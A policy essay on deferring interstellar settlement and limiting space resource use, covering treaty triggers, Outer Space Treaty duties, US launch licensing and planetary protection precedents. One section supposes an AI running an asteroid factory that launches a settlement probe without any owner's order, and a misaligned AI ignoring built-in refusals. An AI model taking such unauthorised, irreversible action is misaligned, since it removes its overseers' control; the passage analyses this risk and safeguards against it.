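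| Peppiatt | Irreversible settlement | Now | Whoever judges the safeguards | Until someone demonstrates safeguards against suffering |
| Deudney | Colonising and militarising space | Now | No route; people give the project up | Open-ended |

### Triggers and expiry dates

A government may be more willing to sign a rule that takes effect only after a specified event, since it would give up little if the event never happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that restrictions on space resources could wait until an intelligence explosion is under way, or until economic activity in space reaches 1% of Earth's. Such "if-then" agreements also let rivals strike a bargain before anyone knows who will be ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resources available after superintelligence to a 20% chance of all of them, but that the winner would have no reason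 to share after winning.

The 1% trigger depends on what counts as the space economy. The usual tallies, which include satellite television and navigation equipment, already come to around half a percent of world output. Ordinary growth in satellite services could therefore set off the trigger before anyone had mined an asteroid. A narrower count, covering only industry that uses material or energy from space, would start near zero and might set off the trigger too late. If such industry doubled every six months while Earth's economy did not grow, it would go from 1% of Earth's economy to matching it in a little over three years, which leaves little time to set up inspections.

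The same trigger would suit interstellar launches poorly, because launching a single probe doesn't require a large space economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less than a minute of the Sun's output. That is less energy per probe than the world now uses in two days, assuming none is wasted. A clause on launches might as well apply from the day of signing, since nobody loses anything by it yet.

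For the other trigger, they suggest that an intelligence explosion begins once AI has automated half the work of machine learning researchers. The AI companies would have to supply the figure for how much work had been automated, and they would have a reason to underreport it if reaching 50% brought restrictions. Inspectors would need access to the companies' internal records long before the threshold was near.

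MacAskill also wants major new laws to lapse unless renewed. In *How to make the future better* he suggests a term of 20 years, or one that ends once the world's computers have done a certain amount of computation. The second kind could be very short. If a law expired after 20 years' worth of computing at today's rate, and computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, it would lapse during its fourth year.

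MacAskill's model is Intelsat, the project that built the first global satellite communications network. It began under interim agreements, with negotiations on permanent terms starting after five years and those terms taking effect four years later. MacAskill says the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. But Intelsat's members all wanted a network, so they had a shared reason to renegotiate. An expiry date on a deferral would protect people from a bad rule that never ends, but it would also let any state that wants to launch end the ban by blocking renewal. The drafters could reduce this problem by keeping the ban in force during renegotiation, though that would take away some of the reassurance that made a temporary rule attractive.

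### The contest over the Sun's energy

A ban that covers only interstellar launches leaves the Solar System open to whoever gets there first. Stone, like MacAskill and Moorhouse, thinks that one actor might outgrow the rest of the world by seizing resources there. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to Russia, which used better weapons to expand its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900 and still owes much of its power to that land. An early lead in space might be even harder to reverse, since rivals would have to escape Earth's gravity to challenge industry already in space.

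Whoever won that contest could also ignore the interstellar ban, because nobody else would be strong enough to enforce it. The ban's effectiveness therefore depends on the outcome of a contest that the ban does not regulate.

A ban on the use of all space resources would be the obvious fix, but it would mean giving up far more. The United States and China both plan to build Moon bases, as 80,000 Hours notes, and companies already hope to mine asteroids. The ban would also cap the world's energy supply. People now use about 20 terawatts, and sunlight delivers about 170,000 terawatts to the planet, which is roughly 8,500 times as much, or 13 doublings. At 3% growth a year, energy use would take about 300 years to reach that ceiling, so a century-long ban would sacrifice little energy. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the ceiling in 13 years. In practice the limit would bind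 sooner, because nobody will cover the whole planet in solar panels and the waste heat would warm it. A total ban would therefore sacrifice much more if AI made growth explosive, which is the situation the deferral is meant for.

MacAskill sees the same ceiling partly as a benefit. He argues that an agreement not to seize unclaimed space resources could lower the plateau of an industrial explosion by about nine orders of magnitude, giving institutions time to adjust. The more dangerous someone thinks very fast growth is, the more likely they are to see this as a benefit.

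Milder rules could restrict owning space resources while allowing their use, cap the number of objects that anyone sends into orbit, or require United Nations approval above a certain quantity. A quantity limit could permit a mine that supplies a Moon base and still stop one company from surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. This seems the most promising compromise, but the states with the best rockets would have to accept it, and they have the most to lose. 80,000 Hours doubts that the world could reach enough multilateral agreement for a serious delay, and leans toward settling the rules of expansion in advance.

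### Four hard cases

**A science probe that someone reprograms.** Centauri Dreams' *Future AI* (2019) distinguishes an "Explorer" probe, which has a specific mission and tightly defined goals, from a "Philosopher" probe, which can build infrastructure when it arrives. A scientist could sincerely describe a beam station that slows later ships as research equipment, even though it would make settlement far easier.

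Even the Explorer is hard to classify, since Centauri Dreams says it may modify its hardware and software to suit what it finds. Its owners could also transmit new instructions years after the inspection. An exemption for scientific purposes therefore relies on an intention that may change. Inspectors could more reliably check what the craft is able to do. A craft that can't slow down, or can't manufacture anything, won't settle a planet whatever software it receives. This test would allow Breakthrough Starshot but stop many genuinely scientific missions that carry a repair workshop, and astronomers would reasonably resent that.

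An interstellar-only rule would allow a crewed Mars base. A ban on using space resources might forbid the crew to make oxygen from Martian air, so it would need an exemption for life support and probably for fuel. Deudney would oppose settling Mars at all. Peppiatt's rule is the hardest to apply, since he leaves the Solar System open but counts an independent colony that can expand further as irreversible. His rule clearly allows a base that depends on supplies from Earth, but a city that makes its own rockets and computers could launch probes itself, and Earth would have little power over it. The rule would need an observable test for when a base becomes an independent colony, such as whether it could survive a five-year halt in shipments.

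*Self-replicating probes are imminent* describes in some detail how people could build a self-replicating interstellar spacecraft from asteroid material. An asteroid mine with a large enough workshop could therefore build one. Under an interstellar-only rule, everything the mine did would be legal until the probe left, when it would be too late to object. A limit on the tonnage a mine may process would give some warning, but not much if its machines can copy themselves, because a plant that doubles its mass every six months grows a thousandfold in five years. A rule against off-Earth factories that build more factories would address the danger earlier and still allow ordinary mining.

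**An AI that acts without an owner's order.** Most of the proposals address states, which in turn control companies. (How far existing law makes states responsible for companies is a separate question.) But if an AI running an asteroid factory decides by itself to build and launch a probe, no person has broken the rule, and the threat of sanctions may not deter the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise a similar problem on Earth when they ask whether a country must hand over a rogue AI agent that has crossed its border, but an asteroid has no host country that could be asked to do so.

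A rule could make owners and their governments liable for any launch by their machines, whoever gave the order, so that an owner couldn't order a launch and then blame the software. Liability encourages caution but doesn't bring a probe back, so some safeguards have to be built into the AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse want developers to decide in advance how AI systems should behave in unusual, high-stakes situations, and to make them refuse to help with extreme power grabs even when these are legal. Developers could add a refusal to build or launch settlement probes. That would help if an obedient AI's owner wanted to cheat, but a badly misaligned AI might ignore it. To guard against a misaligned AI, *AI 2040* relies on keeping powerful systems inside guarded data centres until people can trust them, which would rule out the unsupervised asteroid factory.

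## What the Outer Space Treaty allows and requires

Any deferral would have to fit within existing law. The Outer Space Treaty dates from January 1967, and more than 110 states have joined it, including the United States, Russia and China. *AI in Outer Space* (Bharadwaj and Azcárate Ortega, 2026) compares it to a national constitution, which sets out principles and leaves the detail to other laws. Its 17 articles don't mention settlement probes, self-replication or AI, so anyone asking whether a government may stop a settlement launch has to infer the answer from a few general duties.

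### Who answers for a company's launch

Article VI of the treaty lets companies operate in space but makes their governments responsible for what they do. The House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics' *A Review of the Office of Space Commerce's Mission Authorization Proposal* (2026) traces the article to a compromise during drafting between the Soviet Union, which wanted only states to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted companies to be allowed too.

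Under Article VI, states "bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including private ones, and must ensure that they comply with the treaty. International law doesn't normally hold a government responsible for what a company does on its own initiative. Private activities also "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party", so a government that let its companies launch whatever they liked would be in breach even if nothing went wrong.

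### May a state refuse its own companies?

As far as the treaty goes, yes. A duty to authorize private activities would mean little if a government could never say no.

Article I makes outer space "free for exploration and use by all States", but a state may choose not to exercise that freedom, and several states may promise each other not to, much as countries that fish the high seas agree on catch limits. They can't take the freedom away from a state that hasn't made the promise. Because the freedom belongs to states, a company can't easily use it against its own government. Article I also rules out "discrimination of any kind", so a few states with rockets couldn't reserve settlement for themselves and expect everyone else to accept that as law.

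Article I separately protects "freedom of scientific investigation". MacAskill's version of the rule that lets verified scientific missions leave the Solar System fits that protection better than the version that requires the same international consent for a telescope as for a settlement probe.

It is less clear whether a government has the power under its own law. In *Comments of TechFreedom*, the space lawyer Dunstan (2026) argues that Article VI isn't self-executing, meaning that it has no force inside the United States until Congress passes a law to carry it out. He told the Senate in 2017 that the Constitution gives him the right to go into space. If he is right about Article VI, an American agency can't refuse a launch based on the treaty alone and needs a statute.

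### One private launch through American law

An American company launching a settlement probe from Florida would need a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for the probe's radio. It would need another from the Commerce Department if the probe photographed Earth, but not if it photographed only other worlds. Commerce once proposed to license cameras in orbit around any celestial body, but dropped the idea in 2020 after commenters objected that Congress hadn't given the department that power.

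The main check comes from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses launches and reviews what the rocket carries. eCFR's *Payload review and determination*, the current federal rule, sets two conditions. The company must hold every other licence it needs, and the launch must not jeopardise public safety, property, national security, foreign policy interests or the country's international obligations. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments before it decides. The company has to describe the craft's function, weight and composition, what it will do, how long it will last and any plan for disposing of it. An accurate application for a self-replicating probe would alert any reviewer, because it would include no end date or disposal plan.

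The FAA's *Policy on Requiring Disclosure of Payload Contents* (2024) also requires applicants to list everything on board, including items carried on someone else's craft. This matters if MacAskill and Moorhouse are right that a seed could weigh as little as ten grams, but the requirement depends on applicants being honest.

Today, the FAA could refuse a settlement launch only if it judged that settlement harms American foreign policy or security, and the company could ask for a further review. If the United States joined a binding deferral, the FAA could also refuse under the present rule because the launch would jeopardise an international obligation. But the FAA doesn't make these judgments about payloads that the US government owns or operates, so it couldn't stop a NASA probe this way.

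The review also ends at launch, whereas Article VI requires continuing supervision. The Office of Space Commerce's *Department of Commerce Proposal Responding to Executive Order 14335 Section 5* (2026) acknowledges that existing laws do not cover in-space manufacturing, lunar operations and other new activities. A settlement probe's work would consist almost entirely of such activities. US administrations and Congress have tried to close this gap for a decade. A 2016 White House plan was never adopted, a bill passed the House in 2018 but not the Senate, and in 2023 Congress adopted neither a House bill nor President Biden's rival proposal. SpacePolicyOnline's *Department of Commerce Takes Step Towards Mission Authorization* (2026) attributes much of the delay to a long contest between the Commerce and Transportation Departments over which should be in charge.

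In an August 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Commerce Department to propose a way to authorize such missions. Commerce proposed a certificate, which is voluntary because new regulation would require Congress to act, according to Breaking Defense's *Industry bullish on DoC draft license process for novel space activities* (2026). Mondaq's *Office Of Space Commerce Opens Pilot For Novel Space Mission Authorizations* (2026) reports that Commerce invited companies to join a trial by 5 October 2026, and that certificates issued in the trial have no direct legal effect.

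Even a compulsory version of this scheme would be a poor tool for deferring settlement. Commerce would have to approve an application within 120 days, or 180 if agencies disagreed, unless it found one of four grounds for refusal:

- the applicant probably won't keep its commitments
- the mission could harm national security
- it could breach international obligations or damage foreign relations
- it could endanger public safety or the safety of space operations

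An agency that objects would have to show that the risk is "specific and compelling", that refusal would be effective against it, and that no less restrictive measure would be enough. "Generalized concerns" wouldn't count. A worry that one settlement in ten billion might one day destroy the rest would almost certainly fail this test. Supervision after launch could consist of periodic statements from the company. The strongest penalty Commerce could impose would be to revoke the certificate, which would have no effect on a probe that has left the Solar System.

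The scheme also has legal problems. Dunstan likes its light touch but thinks Commerce has no statutory power to run it and that an executive order can't grant that power. He adds that if a licensed craft caused a collision, a foreign government might argue that granting the licence under an unlawful scheme was itself negligent. Mondaq's *Cleared For Launch* (2026) predicts that a company refused a certificate could sue because Commerce had skipped the formal rulemaking process.

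Other recent changes are meant to speed up launches. The consolidated rule that the FAA (2026) now applies to all launches lets one licence cover many missions, several versions of a vehicle and more than one launch site. AVweb's *FAA Proposes Streamlining Commercial Space Licensing* describes a plan to let the agency waive requirements under 13 federal laws, most of them environmental. ExecutiveGov's *Sean Duffy Unveils 5 FAA Rules to Streamline Space Licensing* (2026) lists five further proposals on matters such as lightning, blast analysis and electronic forms. None of them would remove the security, foreign policy and treaty tests in the payload review, so the part of American law that a deferral would need most remains in place so far.

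### The Swarm satellites

In January 2018 an Indian rocket put four satellites, each about 10 by 10 by 3 centimetres, into orbit for Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up. The FCC had refused the company permission a month earlier because it doubted that ground radar could reliably track anything so small, but Swarm launched them anyway through a broker. The FAA had no authority over the launch because the rocket was Indian and launched from India. The FCC had power over the mission only because the satellites used radio.

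In December 2018 Swarm agreed to pay $900,000 and to report to the FCC before later launches. The next month it announced $25 million in new investment, and in 2019 the FCC approved its plan for a network of 150 satellites. Under Article VI, the United States was responsible for Swarm's activities throughout, even though it had told the company not to launch.

Swarm settled because its business depended on future radio licences. That dependence gives regulators real leverage over satellite operators, but it would give them much less over somebody who wants to launch one settlement probe and may not care about future licences. A probe that communicated by laser might not need a radio licence at all, because the FCC's power covers radio. American export controls would still apply to a craft shipped abroad for launch, but officials wrote them to keep technology from rivals, not to judge what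 a craft will do around another star.

### Must a state refuse?

No article forbids settlement by name, so any duty to refuse it would have to come from a more general provision. The broadest is the opening of Article I, under which the use of space "shall be carried out for the benefit and in the interests of all countries". An irreversible land grab by one company seems against the interests of most countries, but states have flown spy satellites under that clause for decades, and few treat it as requiring anyone's consent.

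A better argument rests on the treaty's requirement of "continuing supervision". One can reasonably argue that a government may not authorize what it can't supervise, and that nobody can supervise a probe that waits more than eight years for a reply from Earth. Dunstan would disagree, because he holds that a country may decide how much to supervise based on how much risk it wants to accept, since it will be liable for any damage anyway. His view is closer to what governments do, but his reasoning works less well for settlement, because the risk falls on people who never agreed to it, and the country that took the risk may be unable to pay for the damage.

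Even if the strict reading were accepted, it would apply only to "non-governmental entities". A government's own probe has to comply with the treaty, but no article requires another authority to supervise it. The strict reading would stop companies but leave the most powerful states free to launch, which is not what supporters of a deferral want.

Article II bars "national appropriation" of outer space by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. A single factory on an asteroid doesn't obviously amount to appropriation, but a swarm of machines that occupies every useful body around a star and keeps others away looks very much like it, whatever its owners call it. If a company announced such a plan in advance, its government would have a strong legal reason to refuse permission, because Article VI makes the government responsible for the company's compliance with the treaty.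 If the company didn't disclose its long-term plans, the government would have no such reason until the machines arrived.

Article IX requires states to act "with due regard to the corresponding interests of all other States Parties" and to avoid harmful contamination of celestial bodies. The contamination rule is the basis for planetary protection. Most lawyers treat due regard as a duty to consider other states' interests, not to yield to them.

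Article III applies general international law to space activities, including states' duty to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of areas beyond any country's borders. The International Court of Justice recognised that duty in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The duty would matter if physicists showed that a planned activity could trigger vacuum decay, but it is much harder to apply to a risk whose probability nobody can estimate.

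So a government probably has no duty today to refuse every settlement launch. But it would be in a weak legal position if it approved a private probe with no plan for supervising it or for keeping the probe's descendants from claiming a star system.

### May a state object to another's launch?

A state may object to another state's plans in space, but the treaty gives it no veto. Article IX requires a government to consult other states before going ahead if it has reason to believe that its own or its nationals' plans could cause "potentially harmful interference" with their peaceful activities in space. A state that fears such interference may also request a consultation. The article sets no deadline, provides no judge and doesn't require the launch to wait until the parties agree.

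The interference also has to affect "activities". A state with a telescope on its way to Proxima could ask for consultations about a settlement probe with the same destination. This would be harder for a state that only hopes to send something there in 200 years, and most of the people with the most at stake in a deferral are in that position.

Under Article VII, the state that launches an object, the state that pays for the launch and the state whose territory or facility hosts it are all liable for damage that the object or its parts cause to another state or its people. The Liability Convention of 1972 makes this liability absolute for damage on the ground, but for damage in space the victim must prove fault. Azcárate Ortega points out that fault is already hard to assign when several parties are involved in a spacecraft, and harder when one of them supplied the AI.

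If a probe's fifth-generation descendant dismantled another country's observatory around a distant star, that country would have to show that somebody on Earth had made a careless design choice decades earlier. It would also have to show that a machine made entirely from local ore is the original object or one of its "component parts", which it isn't in any ordinary sense. No claim could compensate anyone for a star system that somebody else had already filled.

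An objecting state also could not simply destroy the probe. Article VIII leaves jurisdiction and control over a spacecraft with the state that registered it, wherever it goes, and an attack would raise the same problems under the United Nations Charter as an attack on any other state's property. The objecting state can lawfully refuse to sell launches or components, cancel joint missions, and limit trade where its other agreements allow.

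### Which state is "appropriate"

The treaty doesn't define "the appropriate State", and lawyers have argued over the phrase for decades. If a company incorporated in Luxembourg with American owners launches a probe from New Zealand and controls it from Singapore, all four countries have some claim to be the appropriate state. If only one state counts, the company can choose its regulator by choosing where to incorporate. If every state with authority over some part of the mission must approve it, the strictest one decides whether it goes ahead.

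A deferral needs the second reading, or an agreement with the same effect. Article VI refers to one state, which favours the first. But many countries already regulate both what happens on their territory and what their nationals do abroad, and some also review foreign-owned payloads. In 2019 New Zealand published a list of payloads that it won't let anyone launch from its soil, including those meant to destroy other spacecraft and those that contribute to nuclear weapons programmes. It could add settlement probes to that list without other countries' agreement.

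The obvious way for companies to avoid such rules is to get licensed in a more permissive country. Shipowners have long registered their vessels in Panama or Liberia, where the rules are lighter, and *Regulating Outer Space* (2023), an earlier paper by Dunstan, warns that cumbersome American licensing could drive space companies abroad in the same way. *Letter to Senate Space Subcommittee* (2021), from TechFreedom, the think tank where Dunstan works, describes a worse case, in which the licensing country hasn't joined the main space treaties. Then either nobody is clearly responsible for an accident, or the United States is responsible for a company that it had no power to supervise. TechFreedom wanted the United States to deny business to companies licensed in such countries.

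The European Union's draft Space Act takes a similar approach. It would hold foreign operators to European rules if they serve European customers, unless their home country has equivalent rules. Denying access to rich markets is a good way to discipline a company that sells broadband. But a settlement probe has no customers, so regulators would have to threaten its owner's other businesses, if there are any.

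The treaty also doesn't bind states that aren't party to it. Iran, which launches satellites on its own rockets, signed the treaty but never ratified it. International law requires a signatory not to defeat a treaty's purpose before ratifying it, but that duty is vague, and nobody could use it to stop a single launch.

### Launches from off-Earth bases

Responsibility under Article VI covers "national activities in outer space, including the moon and other celestial bodies", so it would apply to a probe that a company built on an asteroid as much as to one launched from Florida.

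Other rules depend on a launch from Earth. Article VII covers states that launch an object "into outer space", but an object made on an asteroid is already in space. Article VIII protects the ownership of things constructed on a celestial body, but it gives jurisdiction to the state that registered an object "launched into outer space". A probe arguably inherits the status of the factory that made it, because someone launched the factory, but this argument weakens as each generation of machines contains less material from Earth.

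American law has the same weakness. The statute behind FAA licensing defines a launch as starting from Earth, so a company sending a probe from the asteroid belt would need no launch licence or payload review. The House's 2023 bill, which would have made companies get certificates for what they do in space, defined a space object as one "that was launched from Earth". Read literally, that definition would have excluded a spacecraft made entirely from asteroid ore. Nobody has had a reason to fix this, because no factory in space can yet build such a spacecraft. It would be easy to fix now, but much harder after a company had invested in such a factory.

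If an AI running the factory decided on its own to launch, lawyers could argue that the launch is still an activity of the company that owns the factory, and so its government's responsibility. But Article VI covers the activities of governmental agencies, non-governmental entities and international organizations, and a court might decide that an AI acting on its own is none of these. That is another reason to make owners and their governments liable for any launch by their machines.

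### Owning what you dig up

The 2015 law on space resources gives American citizens who recover them commercially the right "to possess, own, transport, use, and sell" them. Congress added that the United States was not claiming sovereignty over any celestial body. Defenders of the law often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch but not the water. Ram Jakhu, a space lawyer at McGill University, argued when the law passed that neither states nor companies should be allowed to appropriate space resources. Article II doesn't settle the matter, because it forbids appropriation "by means of use" but doesn't specify whether a mined rock still counts as part of outer space.

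The comparison with fishing works best for small amounts. A company that digs a few tonnes from the Moon leaves the Moon there for everyone else, but one that grinds up an entire asteroid and owns every tonne comes very close to appropriating the asteroid. Dunstan suggests that companies seeking permission should promise not to claim ownership of "an entire celestial body". Article II seems to demand a broader promise, since it makes no exception for claims to part of a celestial body.

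The meaning of "celestial body" is also uncertain. Dunstan cites a definition, adopted by the International Institute of Space Law in 1964, that covers only natural objects that nobody can move from their permanent orbits by artificial means. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 150 metres wide, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. Under the 1964 definition, Dimorphos may no longer be a celestial body. The definition would cover fewer bodies as machines become more powerful, which is the opposite of what a deferral would need.

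Several governments now share the American view of mining. Luxembourg and the United Arab Emirates have their own resource laws, as 80,000 Hours notes. The United States and seven partners launched the Artemis Accords in 2020, and dozens of countries have since signed. The Accords state that extracting resources is not inherently national appropriation. They also provide for "safety zones" around a site, where others should coordinate with the operator before coming close. The Accords are political commitments and aren't legally binding. China and Russia haven't signed and are developing a rival framework for the Moon.

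A deferral on resources would therefore go against a policy that many states have endorsed in public, while a deferral on interstellar launches would not. It wouldn't necessarily require Congress to repeal the 2015 law, however. The right applies only to resources obtained "in accordance with applicable law, including the international obligations of the United States", so a binding international limit on mining would also limit the right. (The Moon Agreement of 1979 tried to settle how mining should begin, and the dispute over whether it imposed a moratorium bears on how a deferral would end.)

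### Where a new agreement is needed

| Part of a deferral | What existing law offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a company's launch from home soil | Article VI and, in the United States, the FAA's payload review | A clear national policy, and power over the craft after release |
| Refusing a company that launches abroad | Article VI, and some national laws that follow citizens abroad | Agreement that every state involved must approve |
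| Holding back governments' own probes | Nothing specific | A binding promise |
| Stopping another state's launch | Consultation under Article IX | A right to withhold consent, and someone to settle disputes |
| Limiting mining in the Solar System | Article II's ban on appropriation | A rule on how much anyone may extract |
| Controlling launches from off-Earth factories | Responsibility under Article VI | Licensing, registration and liability rules that don't depend on a launch from Earth |

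The first row matters because the United States accounted for 217 of the world's 329 commercial launches in 2025, according to ExecutiveGov. A US policy of refusing settlement payloads would cover about two-thirds of the current commercial market without any treaty. It would not affect government launches elsewhere, which are the ones a rival power would care about.

States could close part of that gap by making matching pledges. Several have already promised not to test anti-satellite missiles, though no treaty requires it. Azcárate Ortega thinks voluntary measures are compatible with binding ones and can lead to them. She explains that governments have lately preferred voluntary measures because an agreement now has to satisfy 193 countries, whereas two countries did most of the negotiating in the 1960s. CEPA, a Washington think tank, has published a similar judgment that there is little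 political will for a new space treaty. That is an obstacle to a broad new settlement of space law, but it may be less of one for a short clause about other stars, for the reasons MacAskill and Moorhouse gave.

Under Article XV of the 1967 treaty, an amendment deferring settlement would take effect once a majority of the parties accepted it, but only for the states that had accepted it. Only the United Nations Security Council could impose a deferral on all states. It imposed a comparable obligation in 2004, when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other private groups. To impose a deferral, it would have to find that settlement launches threaten international peace, and any of its five permanent members could block the resolution. All five have advanced space or missile programmes, so a resolution could pass only if the states most able to launch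 had already agreed to wait.

Article XVI lets a state leave the treaty on one year's notice without giving a reason. Many lawyers think the ban on appropriation has become customary law and would bind a state even after it left. A new promise not to launch settlement probes would not be customary law. If it had the same withdrawal clause, a government could announce its withdrawal while still building a probe and legally launch it a year later. Its drafters could ask for ten years' notice instead. That would hold back a government for a long time during an intelligence explosion, but it would be a small concession for a government that expects to need two centuries before it can launch a probe.

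## Planetary protection as a precedent

Planetary protection already limits space missions to prevent irreversible harm. It keeps spacecraft from carrying Earth's microbes to places where they might grow or confuse a search for life, and it guards Earth against anything alive that a spacecraft might bring back. Space agencies have followed it since the 1960s, although no treaty sets its limits. It has worked because it mostly makes missions cleaner and seldom forbids them, but that also makes it an imperfect model for deferring settlement.

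### From the treaty to the launch pad

Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds but sets no numerical limits. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, provides them. A panel of scientists and agency representatives reviews new research and proposes changes for COSPAR's leadership to approve. COSPAR (2026) describes the current policy as voluntary and not legally binding.

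COSPAR sorts missions by where they are going and whether they will touch anything there:

| Category | Typical missions | What the mission team should do |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to Io or to certain asteroids, which reveal little about the origin of life | Basic documentation |
| II | Most missions to the Moon, Venus, comets and the giant planets | Plans and reports, and for lunar landers a list of organic materials |
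| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars, or of icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa | Use clean rooms and keep the chance of a crash low |
| IV | Landers on Mars or icy worlds | Also count and reduce the microbes on board |
| V | Missions that return to Earth | For Mars samples, seal or sterilise everything that touched the planet |

National agencies turn COSPAR's guidelines into their own rules. NASA's rules bind its staff, which COSPAR's policy does not. One NASA document sets the aim, another sets the requirements for robotic missions, and a planetary protection officer must approve the plan for each Mars mission. The National Academies, the main scientific advisers to the US government, found a "regulatory gap" for private missions in their *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018), because Congress had given no agency jurisdiction over them.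 The FAA's payload review fills only part of that gap because it ends at launch.

### The contamination calculation

The astronomer Carl Sagan and his co-author Sidney Coleman worked out the mathematics in the mid-1960s. They wanted scientists to finish a long programme of biological experiments on Mars before there was a sizeable chance that microbes had spoiled the planet. Their example assumed 60 landers, 30 flybys and orbiters, and 1,200 experiments. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection* gives a simple form of the calculation for one spacecraft:

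Pc = N0 × R × PS × PI × PR × Pg

- Pc is the probability that the mission contaminates the planet.
- N0 is the number of microbes on board before sterilisation.
- R is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive.
- PS is the chance that a microbe survives the journey.
- PI is the chance that the craft hits the surface.
- PR is the chance that the microbe gets out.
- Pg is the chance that it then grows.

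Take a lander that carries 300,000 bacterial spores, the dormant form in which some bacteria withstand heat and drought. Suppose that baking it leaves one spore in 10,000 alive, and assume pessimistically that every survivor reaches the surface and escapes, so that PS, PI and PR all equal 1. The result is then 30 × Pg, or 300,000 × Pg if nobody bakes the lander. In 1978 American scientific advisers estimated Pg for three parts of Mars, which gives:

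| Where the spores end up | Pg | Pc without baking | Pc after baking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface, away from the poles | below 10^−10 | below 0.00003 | below 0.000000003 |
| Underground, away from the poles | 10^−8 | 0.003 | 0.0000003 |
| Polar caps | 10^−7 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |

If the limit is 1 in 10,000, the baked lander passes everywhere, while the unbaked one passes only if its spores stay on the open surface. Whether baking is needed therefore depends on Pg, which nobody has measured. Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of it varied by up to ten orders of magnitude.

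COSPAR's limit on the chance that a lander carries even one living organism came from a meeting in Florence in May 1964. According to *Contamination of Mars* (Sagan, Levinthal and Lederberg, 1967), each member of a small study group gave a best estimate of every quantity, and they talked until they settled on 1 in 10,000, which COSPAR adopted. In 1969 COSPAR added an overall limit of 1 in 1,000 on the chance of contaminating a planet during the "period of biological exploration", and gave each country a share. The National Academies trace the 1-in-10,000 limit for Europa to "rather arbitrary estimates" from the early 1960s.

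Almost immediately, some scientists wanted to drop the standards. Norman Horowitz and his colleagues argued that microbes sealed inside a spacecraft would almost never escape, and that any that did would almost never reproduce. Another paper argued that Soviet spacecraft might already have contaminated Mars. Sagan and colleagues replied that a microbe dividing only once a month could, if nothing else limited its growth, give Martian soil as many microbes as Earth's in under a decade. They refused to treat a 1% risk as zero when the stakes were so high, and placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted weaker rules. Supporters of deferring settlement reason in much the same way.

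In *Biological Losses and the Quarantine Policy for Mars*, Steg and Cornell raised a different objection, which also applies to deferral. They counted the knowledge lost when missions fail to collect data as well as the knowledge lost to contamination, and concluded that the standard might be too strict. A rule based only on the harm from launching will almost always favour more caution.

In 1984 COSPAR stopped trying to base its policy mainly on probability and adopted the categories. In 1992 American advisers judged that Earth life was so unlikely to grow on Mars that preventing its spread no longer justified severe sterilisation. They still thought spacecraft should be kept clean to protect later life-detection experiments.

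### What Viking did, and the limits today

NASA's two Viking landers, launched in 1975, went to Mars to look for life. The National Academies' *Approaches to Bioburden Reduction for Lander Missions to Mars* describes how technicians prepared them. They assembled the landers in clean rooms and ran thousands of tests, which found fewer than 300 spores per square metre and fewer than 300,000 on each lander's surfaces. They then sealed each lander in a protective shell and baked it for 30 hours at 111.7°C or more. They inferred from the known heat resistance of a hardy bacterium that baking had cut the number of spores 10,000-fold, and did not count the survivors.

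*New methodology for assessing the probability of contaminating Mars* estimates that each Viking lander had about a 6-in-a-million chance of contaminating the planet. If 60 landers had shared the 1-in-1,000 limit equally, each would have been allowed a chance of about 17 in a million, so the Viking landers would have met even that standard.

Keeping microbes off the Viking spacecraft took over 10% of the project's money, according to the astrobiologists Dirk Schulze-Makuch and Alberto Fairén, whose argument is the subject of Big Think's *How Sterile Do Mars Spacecraft Really Have To Be?* A U.S. Congress hearing put the estimated cost of the whole project above $1 billion.

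Most later missions have done less than Viking. COSPAR allows an ordinary Mars lander an average of 300 spores per square metre, 300,000 on its surfaces and 500,000 in total, which is roughly Viking's level before it was baked. A lander that looks for living organisms, or enters a "special region" where Earth microbes might grow, must carry no more than 30 spores, but the team often has to meet that limit only for the parts that touch the samples or the region. An orbiter can skip these limits if its chance of hitting Mars is at most 1% in its first 20 years and at most 5% in the next 30.

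The cost has fallen accordingly. Bearden and Mahr (2017), in *Cost of Planetary Protection Implementation*, found that planetary protection took between 0.4% and 1.1% of the budgets of six recent or planned NASA missions, averaging 0.8%. They warned that some costs were probably hidden in the hardware budgets, and they put the figure for a life-detection lander at about 5%. Blizovsky (2026), in *לקראת משימות מאוישות*, an article on an Israeli science site, reports that the European Space Agency (ESA) estimated up to about 5% for its Rosalind Franklin rover.

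### Why agencies follow a voluntary rule

Agencies comply with planetary protection rules partly because the scientists whose missions bear the cost of clean spacecraft also need them. Viking's instruments were so sensitive that a contaminated lander might have detected microbes it had carried from Earth. The National Academies wrote that it "seemed pointless to go to Mars to detect terrestrial bacteria".

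NASA, the biggest space agency, has usually led changes to COSPAR's guidance, often to settle a question raised by one of its own missions, and it puts nothing into its own policy that the US government hasn't accepted. NASA's *Restructured COSPAR Planetary Protection Policy Recently Released* (2024) lists Chinese, Russian, Indian and Emirati organisations among those involved in the latest overhaul. Agencies that take part in writing the rules can comply without feeling that a rival has imposed them.

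COSPAR also leaves agencies a lot of discretion. It asks them to share their plans before launch and report on their methods within six months after it, but it doesn't inspect spacecraft. The evidence for good compliance therefore comes largely from the agencies' own reports.

NASA's Mars 2020 mission, which put the Perseverance rover on Mars, shows what happens when the rule becomes inconvenient. NASA's planetary protection office wanted Viking-level cleanliness for the equipment that would collect samples for return to Earth. The engineers, who had a budget of $2.1 billion and had to reuse an existing rover design, said baking the whole craft would ruin hardware and release organic vapours that would spoil the science. The two sides argued for about three years and eventually agreed on a limit of one living organism per sample. The office still objected to how the engineers calculated it,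 but NASA's headquarters sided with the engineers.

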